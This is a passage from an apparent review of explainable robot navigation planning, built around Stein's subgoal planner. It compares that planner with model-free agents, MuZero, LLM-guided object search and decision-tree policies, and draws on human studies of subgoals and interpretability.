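The link with behaviour was weaker. Correa and colleagues looked at trips for which several routes were equally short, and checked whether participants had gone through the place they later named as a subgoal. They had done so 75.3% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected from choosing randomly among the shortest routes. With this many participants the difference is statistically solid, but it is under five percentage points. Correa and colleagues suggest that the delay of several minutes between the trips and the questions weakened the relationship. But they also taught participants what a subgoal was and told them that setting one might help, which could have encouraged the behaviour being measured.

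In a much smaller study, *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) asked ten people to mark exactly two subgoals for a machine on each of two maps. One map showed four rooms joined by narrow openings, which the study calls hallways, and the other showed a pinball table. Half of the participants put a subgoal in a hallway on the first map. On the second, they favoured the gaps and branch points between obstacles. Because the number was fixed, the study can't show how many subgoals people would choose on their own.

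Okudo and Yamada used the subgoals to give a learning program extra reward along the way. In the four rooms, the program needed about 36 attempts to get its route below 50 steps with the human subgoals and 38 with random ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Places that people find natural therefore helped the program little more than random places did, perhaps because about 65% of the random places were already on a best route.

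In a third task, five other people typed instructions for a robot arm that had to pick up an object and move it. They could list any number of subgoals, and all five gave the same two: reach a position from which the arm can grasp the object, then grasp it. The sample is very small, but this is the most direct evidence for the criterion, because people used their own words and described achievements instead of joint movements.

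In the navigation experiments, participants could see or learn the whole layout, so a subgoal was a place to pass through on a known route. In Stein's planner, choosing a subgoal means exploring a region that may turn out to be a dead end. The experiments make it plausible that people would also divide an unfamiliar building into a few regions, but did not test this.

### "Subgoal 0"

In Stein's illustration of a generated explanation, the robot's options are called "Subgoal 0" and "Subgoal 1", and a map shows where they are. The words "classroom" and "hallway" come from his discussion of what a person would say. He writes that a human might identify the long passages in his simulated university buildings as hallways, but the planner has no category for them.

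Whether this meets the criterion depends on how strictly one reads it. If pointing and saying "that way" counts as naming a choice, the planner does well, because someone looking at the map can see that Subgoal 0 is the door on the left. The number is much less useful to someone who hears the explanation over a radio, or to an engineer who reads the records of a thousand journeys. To discover that the robot overrates classrooms, the engineer would have to look at every map and work out which of the numbered frontiers were classrooms.

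Frontiers can also divide space differently from how people do. Desks and cabinets may break the edge of the visible area into several pieces, giving the robot several subgoals where a person sees one room. Conversely, a single frontier across a wide lobby may hide several corridors that a person would want to discuss separately.

Naming a choice can suggest the wrong reason for it. Most people expect a classroom to be a dead end, so if the robot entered one because its camera had detected a second door at the back, "I chose the classroom" leaves out the detail that makes the choice sensible. "The room with two doors" would be a better name here, but a strange one in other situations.

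People would not all choose the same name for a place. One person may call a room a classroom, another may call it a seminar room, and a caretaker may know it only as Room 214. People also agree only partly on which places matter, even when they don't have to name them. In the experiment by Correa and colleagues, a participant's subgoal choices correlated at about 0.7 on average with those of everyone who had learned the same network.

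### When the robot makes its own abstractions

Engineers usually choose a robot's high-level actions, so these tend to have names, unlike abstractions that a robot builds itself. Konidaris and colleagues show that the symbols a robot needs for planning follow from its skills. If a robot has to fetch a key and open a lock, and already has skills for approaching both, picking up the key and using it, it can plan with four yes-or-no facts: whether it is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. The same facts are enough in a tiny grid world and on a real robot with cameras and motors, because the skills handle the additional detail.

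Konidaris and colleagues also built a robot that learned its symbols from its own sensor data. One symbol indicated that a cupboard door was open, which the robot needed to know before it could pick up a bottle inside. "Open" is a fair name for this symbol but perhaps not an exact one, because the robot needs the door open far enough for its arm, whereas a person might call the door open when it is slightly ajar. *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning*, by the same researchers, defines symbols as names for probability distributions, which an everyday word seems even less likely to match.

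The vocabulary may also change. In *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, Konidaris (2015) notes that adding new high-level skills must produce a new representation. A user who has learned what the robot's symbols mean might have to relearn some of them after the robot acquires a skill.

One way to avoid the problem is to give the robot the words before it learns. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) takes symbols such as HandEmpty(robot) and Grasped(robot, stick) as given and has the robot learn skills that lead from one to the other, so each skill has a readable description from the start. *Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions* pairs demonstrations with short instructions such as "collect-wood, then craft-boat", and the robot learns a test for each term. By contrast, *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025)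 learns both symbols and skills from raw demonstrations. This requires less preparation, but somebody has to find out afterwards what the symbols mean.

An algorithm can also pick out the important moments in a plan without naming them. In *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021) look for states that are hard to bypass. Their program simulates a few random actions from a state, lets the robot continue towards its goal, and counts how often the robot passes through that state again. The only doorway between two rooms would score highly. The method assumes that the person and the robot divide the world into the same states, which they admit may not be true. It also leaves the wording of the explanation to other work.

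### Symbols as a shared language

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that an AI system should be able to communicate in symbols its users already understand. They consider this better than having people learn the machine's internal representations, or having the two sides exchange raw data such as images, videos and recorded movements. They think raw data alone would demand too much mental effort from people once tasks become complex. They suggest that this burden may be why humans developed symbolic language, and point out that basketball players have terms even for moves that are mostly a matter of practice.

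Kambhampati and colleagues also apply their argument to instructions. If a user tells the robot to stay out of classrooms, a planner that represents only numbered frontiers cannot comply. It needs a test for "classroom" that matches what the user means by the word. They think it reasonable to expect that people agree well enough on everyday words, with some cultural variation, but they do not measure this agreement. For specialised fields, they recommend collecting examples from users.

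In their design, the system can decide in any representation, symbolic or not, and a separate layer translates between that representation and the user's vocabulary, as in methods that attach human concepts to an opaque agent afterwards. They mention the symbols of Konidaris and colleagues as an example of internal abstractions that may make no sense to people.

There are strong reasons to keep human vocabulary out of the planner. Kambhampati and colleagues observe that systems with human-designed representations often perform worse than systems that learn their own. Stein similarly notes that for robots that see with cameras, it is often unclear how to simplify what they know without making their decisions worse. In the cupboard example, a robot that planned with the everyday meaning of "open" might reach for the bottle through a gap too narrow for its arm. A fixed vocabulary also can't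 suit both the visitor who says "classroom" and the caretaker who says "Room 214", but a translation layer could. Some useful distinctions may have no human word, and for these Kambhampati and colleagues propose that the system teach people a new concept.

The translation layer can be wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the tests for human concepts will be noisy and that the vocabulary will usually be incomplete. A user could then receive a fluent explanation that does not reflect how the planner made its decision.

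Stein's planner limits this danger because its choices are regions that a person can point to, even though its calculations use no words. If an engineer adds a program that recognises types of room, and it mistakes a storeroom for a classroom, the explanation will contain the wrong noun but will still describe the region and the three estimates that the planner compared. For a robot in a building, it therefore seems more important that the planner's choices correspond to things people can pick out than that the planner has names for them.

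## Consequences that the planner works out explicitly

When a robot's choices are regions that can be pointed to, people can ask what would happen after each choice. Stein's second criterion requires the planner to have worked this out before it chose. A model-based planner does this with a model, a component that predicts what each action may lead to. A model-free planner uses observations to choose an action, or to score each action, without explicitly predicting what would follow.

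Model-free planners usually learn by trial and error. If short journeys have tended to follow entering rooms like this one, entering gets a good score. The score can be very accurate, and in principle can equal the expected journey length that a model-based planner would compute.

### Questions that a bare score cannot answer

In the earlier example, the expected distance was 89.5 metres if the robot tried the classroom first and 123.75 metres if it tried the hallway first. A model-free planner that had learned these two numbers would also enter the classroom. But no one could tell from the two numbers what the robot would do if the classroom turned out to be a dead end.

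Averages also don't show the risk. In the example, the journey through the classroom is 85 metres nine times in ten and 130 metres otherwise, which averages 89.5 metres. A journey that was certain to be 89.5 metres would get the same score.

The subgoal planner can answer such questions with the numbers it has already used. The answers below still assume that the last remaining region always leads to the goal.

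| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is the classroom to be a dead end? | 10% |
| What would the robot do then? | Turn back and take the hallway, for a total of 130 m |
| How much longer is that than going straight down a hallway that leads to the goal? | 20 m |
| When would the robot try the hallway first? | If the classroom's chance of leading to the goal were below about 14% |

People can question a model-free planner too, by changing its input. For example, they could edit the back door out of the camera image and see whether the score for the classroom drops. But to ask about a dead end, they would have to make up everything the robot would have seen inside the room.

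Stein links this criterion to Lipton's algorithmic transparency, which concerns how a model learns, but a planner can satisfy either without the other. Some simple model-free methods have guarantees about learning but predict no consequences. The subgoal planner predicts consequences but gets its estimates from a deep neural network, and deep networks had no such guarantees when Lipton wrote. If a planner meets the criterion, a person can follow its calculation from the estimates to the choice, which is closer to Lipton's decomposability.

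### MERLIN

Stein's example of the model-free approach is MERLIN, the agent in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018). They tested it in virtual environments where it had to remember things that were out of sight. In one task, MERLIN searched an unfamiliar set of rooms for a goal, then had to find its way back after the program moved it to a random place. In the largest environments, it returned to the goal more than twice as often as the other agents tested. It also outperformed professional human testers on the navigation tasks.

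At each step, one part of MERLIN compresses the current observation into a much shorter list of numbers and stores the list in memory. Another part, the policy, reads the memory and gives a probability for each of six movements, such as moving forward or rotating left. MERLIN never compares where two routes would lead, and its output covers only the next movement. The subgoal planner, by contrast, chooses between regions and plans what to do if the first one fails.

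Although MERLIN is labelled "model-free", it does make predictions. Wayne and colleagues train its memory component to predict what the agent will observe next, and they describe this component as a "world model". But its purpose is to form useful memories, and the policy doesn't use it to try out actions in advance. MERLIN also predicts future reward, and this prediction rises as the agent approaches a goal it can't yet see. Because the prediction is a single score, it doesn't show what the agent expects to find on the way.

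Researchers can still recover some of what MERLIN has stored. Wayne and colleagues worked out the goal's position from the agent's internal numbers with an average error of 1.67 squares on a 15-by-15 grid. They also found that one of the memory's three reading mechanisms often retrieved memories of places along the route, particularly doorways near the room with the goal. A person might well mention such things in an explanation, but the researchers found them by analysing the agent separately. The findings also concern places that MERLIN had already seen, whereas a person who asks about a closed classroom wants to know what the robot expects to find inside.

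### How far ahead people look

The criterion rests on Stein's untested observation that people explain such decisions by listing what an action might lead to. In *Approximate planning in spatial search* (2024), Kryven, Yu and colleagues tested something close to it. Participants searched on-screen mazes for a hidden exit. They could see the corridors from above, but black tiles covered the rooms until their character had a view into them. Every black tile was equally likely to hide the exit. Participants were told to use as few steps as possible and could earn a bonus.

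The best possible searcher would compare rooms by the expected number of steps to the exit:

$$C = s + p\,e + (1-p)\min C_{\text{next}}$$

Here s is the number of steps to a point from which the room is visible, p is the chance that the exit is there, and e is the average number of further steps if it is. With s, p and e in place of D, P_S and R_S, this equation is the same as the subgoal planner's, except that it has no R_E term because one look reveals the whole room.

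Kryven and colleagues compared this ideal with several alternatives. In one, the searcher has a limited horizon and gives less weight to what happens after a failed search, so the last term is multiplied by a number γ between 0 and 1. In another, the searcher misjudges probabilities. The simplest were one-step rules, such as going to the nearest room.

The first experiment had 116 participants and 40 mazes, most with only two rooms. The ideal searcher predicted people's first choices poorly, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.81 for a limited-horizon model that also allowed for rough counting of the tiles. The best one-step rule did nearly as well as the best planning model and far better than the ideal searcher, so people's choices in these small mazes were only weak evidence that they planned ahead.

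For the second experiment, Kryven and colleagues designed 23 larger mazes, with four to ten rooms each. At the start of each maze, every direction led to a room of the same size at the same distance, so a one-step rule could not favour any of them. The directions differed only in what the searcher could reach afterwards. The planning models fitted the 100 participants' choices clearly better than the one-step rules did. Participants whose choices suggested a longer planning horizon also took more time before their first move and less before later ones, as one would expect if they had planned several moves at the start.

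A limited horizon can change the decision at the classroom door. Suppose the classroom has only a 10% chance of leading to the goal. The robot gives full weight to what follows a failure, so it would follow the hallway, which is the shorter plan by less than two metres. A person who gives 90% weight to everything after a failure would look into the classroom first, because that plan is then about 114 metres and the hallway plan about 120. The two would disagree even though they had the same estimates.

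People may also weigh the probabilities differently. Kryven and colleagues used a standard formula for this,

$$\pi(p) = e^{-|\ln p|^{\beta}}$$

in which β = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the second experiment the average fitted value was 0.35. At that value, a 10% chance counts as about 26% and a 90% chance as about 63%. Discounting and probability weighting predict many of the same choices, and the experiments could not rule out either. Discounting has the better support, because some choices in the first experiment fitted only that explanation. In one maze, two rooms had the same number of tiles and were equally far away, but one was compact and the other long. About 70% of participants went to the compact room first.

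Other studies suggest that people look ahead in some situations and hardly at all in others. In *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019), participants who couldn't see the maze usually headed straight for the goal. In one maze, this led almost all of them into a dead end, much as it would lead an optimistic robot there. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* found that planners that look far ahead matched people well, but its task left everything visible. A later study with the maze search task, *Cognitive maps are generative programs* (2025), modelled people as dividing a maze into fragments and planning a search of each one.

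These results support a modest version of Stein's premise. People can consider what they would do after a failed search, but they look less far ahead than an ideal planner. However, the experiments tested where people went, while the premise is about how they explain their decisions. Getting the probabilities was also easier for the participants, who could count tiles, than for the robot, which has to estimate them from the look of a doorway.

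### Models that are hard to read

A planner can work out the consequences of its actions without being able to express them in terms people understand. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced a well-known example, the game-playing program MuZero. One network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state, and a third estimates which moves are promising and how well the game will turn out. MuZero uses these networks to search through many sequences of moves before each move it plays.

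MuZero is model-based, but its hidden states don't have to resemble the game. It is trained only to predict the quantities its search uses, such as future scores and good moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of model "value-equivalent", meaning that it keeps what matters for control and may lose other details. A robot that planned this way could predict what would happen in the classroom, but its prediction would be a list of unlabeled numbers.

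In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tried to make MuZero's hidden states readable. For Go, Gomoku and three Atari games, they trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns each hidden state back into a picture of the game. The decoder had no consistent effect on how well MuZero played.

The pictures were good for board positions a few moves ahead but blurry for positions 20 moves ahead. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the ball was missing. Guei and colleagues also decoded a search tree from Gomoku, in which the first player with five stones in a row wins. Some branches placed a stone on an occupied point, and others continued after the game was over.

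MuZero plays well despite such errors, partly because its search averages estimates over many positions and some of the errors cancel out. But the errors make its moves awkward to explain, because a faithful account of why MuZero chose a move would have to include futures that can't happen.

The subgoal planner's model also leaves out nearly everything about unseen space. It is easier to interpret because engineers decided in advance what its three estimates should stand for. Training does not fully enforce those meanings, because Stein's 2021 procedure uses labelled examples only for P_S and not for the two costs. Stein's second criterion alone would not exclude MuZero, but MuZero's hidden states fail the third, which requires a small number of quantities that people understand.

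### Plans inside a model-free agent

There is also evidence that a planner without an explicit model can work out consequences internally. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. The agent is a neural network that learned the game by trial and error, and it has no component for predicting what a move will do. Bush and colleagues counted it as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and chose moves under their influence.

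Bush and colleagues first guessed that such a plan might include, for each square of the board, whether the agent will step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent will push a box off it and which way. They then trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to read these facts from the network's internal activity. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. When the researchers drew the results as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a mistake.

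The routes also changed in ways that looked like planning. They grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced an obvious but blocked route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the plans they decoded became more accurate.

A probe might pick up information that the network contains but never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built puzzles with a short and a long solution, then altered the network's activity to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the first step of the long route as part of the plan. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the puzzle the long way. The table gives the success rates for the three layers of the network, with random changes of similar size for comparison.

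| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random change | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random change | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the plans help to control the agent's behaviour. So "model-free" describes how engineers built an agent, and does not show that the agent ignores the future. Stein claimed only that model-free planners estimate consequences implicitly and that this makes their behaviour harder to understand. The work Bush and colleagues had to do to read one agent's plans fits that claim well.

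Their method would also be harder to apply to a robot in a building. The Sokoban board has 64 squares, all visible, and every move has a predictable result. The network's internal layout matches the board square by square, so the researchers knew where to look, but they still had to choose which concepts to look for. They found similar evidence in a second game and in a different type of network, but whether agents in general learn to plan this way is still unknown. Because nothing in Sokoban is hidden, the agent needs only one route to each target. A robot that doesn't know what is in the classroom needs a plan for each outcome, and these experiments don't show whether a model-free agent would form such plans.

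### The same language model in two roles

A language model can choose a robot's next action directly, or it can supply an estimate to a planner that works out the consequences. Paudel and colleagues compared the two in March 2026. In their experiments, a robot looks for an object in a home. It knows the rooms and the "containers", a term that covers tables and beds as well as cabinets, but not what they hold. In the direct version, the language model receives a description of the home, including the distances between rooms, and names the container to search next. In the other version, it only estimates P_S, the chance that a given container holds the object. The planner then computes

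$$Q = D + R_{\text{search}} + (1-P_S)\,Q_{\text{next}}$$

where D is the distance to the container and R_search is the cost of searching it, which was zero in the simulations. To keep the calculation fast, the planner considers up to eight containers at a time, favouring likely and nearby ones.

The equation matters because the most likely place is not always the best place to start. In an invented example, a mug has a 70% chance of being on a shelf 12 metres away and a 20% chance of being on a table 2 metres away, and the two are 10 metres apart. A robot that tries the shelf first travels an average of 12 + 0.3 × 10 = 15 metres before it finds the mug or has searched both places. If it tries the table first, the average is 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 metres.

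In an earlier experiment, described in *Enhancing Object Search by Augmenting Planning with Predictions from Large Language Models*, Hossain, Paudel and Stein isolated this effect by giving two planners the same kind of probability estimates from the language model GPT-4o. Over 200 simulated homes, a robot that always went to the container most likely to hold the object travelled 16.8 metres on average, slightly more than a robot that went to the nearest container, which travelled 16.1 metres. A robot that used the equation travelled 11.7 metres.

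Paudel and colleagues tested their two versions in 150 simulated homes. They wrote three prompts for the probability estimates. Two described the home and gave an example, while the third, a bare prompt, contained only the question. The table shows the average travel cost for each language model.

| Language model | Names the container | Supplies P_S, best prompt | Supplies P_S, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
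| GPT-5 Mini | 274.94 | 242.38 | 263.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 233.41 | 215.59 | 266.20 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 283.60 | 217.12 | 218.78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 806.38 | 281.05 | 313.24 |

A robot that always searched the nearest container had an average cost of 354.34. With the best prompts, the equation lowered the cost by 11.8% for GPT-5 Mini and 7.6% for Gemini. The smallest model, Llama, gained the most. It did much worse than the nearest-first rule when it chose the containers itself, but the planner beat that rule using Llama's probability estimates.

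The comparison somewhat favors the equation because it sets the best of three prompts against a single prompt for direct choice. With the bare prompt, Gemini did worse using the equation than when it chose the container itself, and its average over all three prompts is about 235, no better than direct choice. However, both prompts that described the home beat direct choice, and they are the fairer comparison because the direct-choice prompt also included a description.

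Paudel and colleagues also ran five searches with a real robot in an apartment with nine containers, using GPT-5 Mini. The robot travelled an average of 21.3 metres when the language model chose and 15.1 metres when it supplied probabilities through the bare prompt. Most of the difference came from the searches for a phone, a remote control and a wallet. The distances were identical for a pillow and nearly identical for a blanket.

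After each search, the robot could also work out how far it would have travelled with a different prompt or language model. This let it find a good combination faster than by trial and error alone. The method doesn't require an explicit model, since it also works for the direct version. It needs only a record of where the object was and a set of choices, such as "search the dresser", that the robot can replay on its map. It therefore depends more on Stein's first criterion than on his second.

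Paudel and colleagues measured how far the robot travelled but did not test whether anyone understood its decisions. The language models in their main comparison were small ones from 2025, and the much stronger models released since might choose containers well enough to close the gap in distance. Even so, a person who asked why the robot went to the dresser would learn more from the version with the equation, because the equation's inputs might show that the dresser was only three metres away and had a 30% chance of holding the blanket.

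## Few outcomes and few numbers

A person can easily take in a distance of three metres or a 30% chance, but a robot in a large building may have a dozen places to explore, each with its own distances and probabilities. Stein's third criterion requires that a plan involve only a few understandable quantities. This is in line with simulatability, Lipton's term for a person's ability to work through a model. Stein argues that ordinary planning over beliefs fails this test because, on long journeys, it needs more time and memory than even a computer has. To meet the criterion, a planner has to simplify both the belief and how it models the future.

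### Counting what remains

If each action can lead to ten different observations, a full belief tree has 100 million possible endings after eight actions, even when the sequence of actions is fixed. The subgoal planner allows only two outcomes per action, one of which ends the journey, so a plan to try eight regions has nine possible endings. The robot either reaches the goal through one of the eight regions or finds that all eight are dead ends.

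Even with only three estimates per subgoal, the total can be large. In Stein's training data, a single decision could involve more than a dozen panoramic images, so a decision with twelve subgoals and 36 estimates is realistic. The planner also needs the distance from the robot to each frontier and between each pair of frontiers, though a person could check those on the map.

| Subgoals | Estimates | Distances | Possible orders |
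|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 24 |
| 8 | 24 | 36 | 40,320 |
| 12 | 36 | 78 | 479,001,600 |

Stein thinks three numbers for every subgoal are too many to present at once, and his explanations can be limited to the four numbers that matter most.

Even a planner that considers only eight subgoals at a time, like the one Paudel and colleagues used, has 40,320 orders to compare. A person who took one minute to work out the expected cost of each would need four weeks without a break. A program can save work because the best way to continue depends only on which regions have failed and where the robot is now. With eight regions there are 1,024 such combinations, still too many to go through by hand.

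Checking one comparison is much easier. Someone who asks why the robot prefers the classroom to the hallway needs two totals, like the 89.5 and 123.75 metres in the earlier example. With eight regions, each total has eight terms, and how many matter depends on the probabilities. If each region has a 50% chance of leading to the goal, the robot gets as far as the eighth less than 1% of the time, so a person can ignore most of the list. With a 10% chance each, it gets there 48% of the time, so the later terms still matter.

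The comparison shows only that one order is better than another. The person has to trust the program's search to know that no third order is better than both.

### A short answer, a short rule and a short calculation

"The classroom, because it probably leads to the goal and is quick to check" is a short description of a choice. To make that choice, the robot used a neural network to process a dozen images and searched through thousands of possible orderings. So a short description doesn't imply a short policy, which a person could read as a complete rule for every situation, or a short computation, which would get from the situation to the action in a few steps.

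A policy and its computation can also differ in length. Lipton's large decision tree with short paths is a long policy, but each decision takes only a short computation. The subgoal planner's policy is easy to state, "compare the orders and start with the best", but its search takes a long time to carry out.

Stein asks for a short description of each action's consequences, and the subgoal planner provides one. The planner is not simulatable in Lipton's strict sense, because nobody could work out the robot's choice by hand from the camera images and the network's weights. But a person who starts from the three estimates can work out the choice by hand when there are only two or three regions.

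### Experiments on size and understanding

The criterion assumes that people understand a model better when it has fewer numbers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum. The model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, for some participants and eight for others. Only some participants could see the weights. Everyone saw the same apartments, with all eight features listed, and the same predictions.

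In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those with a model first guessed what it would predict. Their guesses were most accurate when they could see the weights of a two-feature model. Participants who saw the weights of an eight-feature model guessed least accurately, worse than those whose model was hidden. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same pattern.

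The result for spotting errors was less encouraging. The model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. Using two features instead of eight made no strong difference to how much participants corrected it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd apartment. In their third experiment, 1,000 new participants wrote their own estimates before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, with 800 people, a warning about the unusual combination of rooms essentially removed the difference. An engineer busy checking a robot's 36 estimates might similarly overlook a "no exit" sign on the classroom door. If so, asking engineers for their own choice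 first could help, as could warning them when a building looks unlike the ones used in training.

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) examined which kinds of complexity slow people down. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of 367, excluding the rest mainly for failing practice questions. Participants used written rules to choose food or medicine for aliens, so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew. They had to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was correct.

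The rules varied in length, in how often conditions reappeared, and in how many new concepts they introduced. A new concept was a combination of conditions that participants had to evaluate before applying a rule. The table shows the estimated extra time for correct answers.

| Addition to the rules | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One new concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| One line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
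| One more item in each rule's output | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One repetition of the conditions | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

New concepts had the clearest effect, and the effect of repetition was not statistically significant. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed.

For the subgoal planner, this suggests that learning what P_S, R_S and R_E mean may be harder than reading about one more region. Describing twelve subgoals takes more numbers than describing two, but the same three concepts. Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time, the opposite of what Lage and colleagues had expected. If this also applies to robot plans, "the distance wasted if this is a dead end" may work better than "R_E", at least for someone who hears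 it only once.

People took the longest on questions about a changed fact and generally made the most mistakes on them. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a technical report on the same experiments, Lage and colleagues suggest that people first worked through the original case and then the change. A robot's counterfactual explanation would give the listener the answer without that work, but anyone checking it would still have to do both calculations.

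Neither team studied robots, and their participants judged separate cases, so one answer never affected the next. A newer paper, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), uses the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which involves sequences of decisions. Its 50 participants saw situations from the game, together with a decision tree that imitates a trained game-playing network, and had to infer which move the tree would choose. They all used the same tree, so the experiment can't show whether a smaller one would have been easier.

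The tree also shows that a short calculation can explain little. In one example, three comparisons lead to a move: feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97, and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Anyone can follow these steps in seconds, but they learn nothing about ghosts or corridors because the features come from a neural network and have no names.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses the number of leaves in a tree as a proxy for its interpretability, and acknowledges that only controlled user studies can validate such a measure. The evidence that fewer numbers would help people understand a robot's plan therefore still comes mostly from studies with tasks about apartments and aliens.

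### Compressing the finished policy

Engineers can compute a good policy and then compress it, instead of simplifying the planner's model. An approximate copy can be misleading. In a spacecraft-landing game, Qian and colleagues found that a decision tree chose the same action as one trained network in 78% of situations but earned only 46% of its score. Another simple model agreed with the network in 73% of situations but earned almost twice the network's score.

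Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, avoid this problem by reproducing the original policy exactly. They start from a finite-state controller, a policy with a small memory. The controller consists of nodes, one of which is active at any time. Each node has a table that gives an action for every observation. A second table gives the next active node, based on the current observation and the one that follows the action.

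In the introductory example by Azeem and colleagues, a mouse in a maze can sense only the walls around it, so several squares look identical. At squares labelled "blue", the mouse goes up if the first node is active and down if the second is. The active node stands for the part of the mouse's history that matters. Azeem and colleagues replace both tables of every node with decision trees, with questions such as "Can I go left?" or "Is the fuel tank full?". The table below gives the total sizes for some of their test problems.

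| Problem | Controller nodes | Choosing actions: table rows → tree nodes | Switching nodes: table rows → tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 grid | 7 | 22 → 9 | 24 → 9 |
| Refuel, 6 × 6 grid | 5 | 50 → 39 | 555 → 45 |
| Avoid, 6 × 6 grid | 9 | 447 → 209 | 121,837 → 1,381 |
| Rocks, 4 × 4 grid | 52 | 627 → 740 | 22,634 → 3,578 |
| Intercept, 7 × 7 grid | 5 | 575 → 289 | 176,714 → 19,551 |

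Over the eleven problems, the trees for switching nodes were on average 13.5 times smaller than the tables, and the trees for choosing actions were 1.7 times smaller. In a second set of problems, the factors were 5.5 and 1.7. These reductions are large, but a tree with 19,551 nodes is still unreadable. Even a small controller can take a long time to compute. One with only three nodes took 79 minutes, while converting it into trees took 23 seconds.

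Azeem and colleagues accept tree size as a practical measure of how explainable a single tree is, but doubt it is enough when behaviour depends on history. In the Refuel problem, a rover on slippery ground must cross a grid without running out of fuel. The trees show that it goes south, then east, then north to the wall, then west to the wall. Azeem and colleagues had to infer from these moves that the rover was going in circles. The loop brings it back to the corner where it can refuel, unless it reaches a second fuel station first.

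The Obstacle problem illustrates this with much smaller trees. A robot starts from one of four places but can't tell which, and it can sense only whether it has hit an obstacle or reached the exit. Each tree for choosing actions is tiny, and most are a single instruction such as "go west". The sequence is clever because it leads to the exit from all four starting places, but none of the trees shows this.

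A compressed policy shows what the robot will do in each situation, but not what it expects to happen. If the robot at the classroom door had such a policy, a person who asked "Why not the hallway?" could see the conditions that sent it into the classroom, but not the 10% chance of a dead end or the 20 extra metres it would add. The method also requires a complete POMDP of the problem, including a list of possible states, which a robot entering an unmapped building doesn't have.

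### What two outcomes leave out

The subgoal planner's description is short partly because it treats every region as either a way through or a dead end. It leaves out the possibility of exploring part of a region and turning back, so it can overestimate the travel needed to try a region. If the robot sees after 20 metres that the hallway bends away from the goal, it can turn around, but its travel estimate for the hallway includes exploring the whole region.

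The two outcomes also leave out what one region can reveal about others. Suppose one of two hallways leads to the goal, both are equally likely, and each is 100 metres long. A robot that picks one and has to come back half the time travels 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (200 + 100) = 200 metres on average. An alcove ten metres away has a floor plan on the wall. If the robot goes there and back to read it first, it travels 20 + 100 = 120 metres. But the subgoal planner treats the alcove as a region with no chance of leading to the goal, so it counts the detour only as 20 metres added to the 200, and the robot stays away. The value-of-information term that Arnob and Stein added in 2024 addresses this kind of case.

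Averages can hide rare disasters. Suppose two rooms are both dead ends. The robot always travels 30 metres to check the first. To check the second, it travels 20 metres 99% of the time, but in the remaining 1% a door locks behind it and a detour brings the total to 1,020 metres. R_E is 30 metres for both rooms, so an explanation in terms of the three subgoal properties would be the same for both, even though a person waiting for the robot might care a great deal about the difference.

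An engineer could add the missing outcomes, but they would require more numbers. Giving "locked in" its own probability and cost would raise the count from three numbers per subgoal to five, or from 36 to 60 for twelve subgoals. Outcomes that change what the robot should do next would complicate the plan further. If the robot could learn one of two things from each failed attempt, and the best next region depended on which, a plan for eight regions would be a tree with up to 255 decisions instead of a list of eight names.

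## Turning the planner's numbers into an explanation, and testing it

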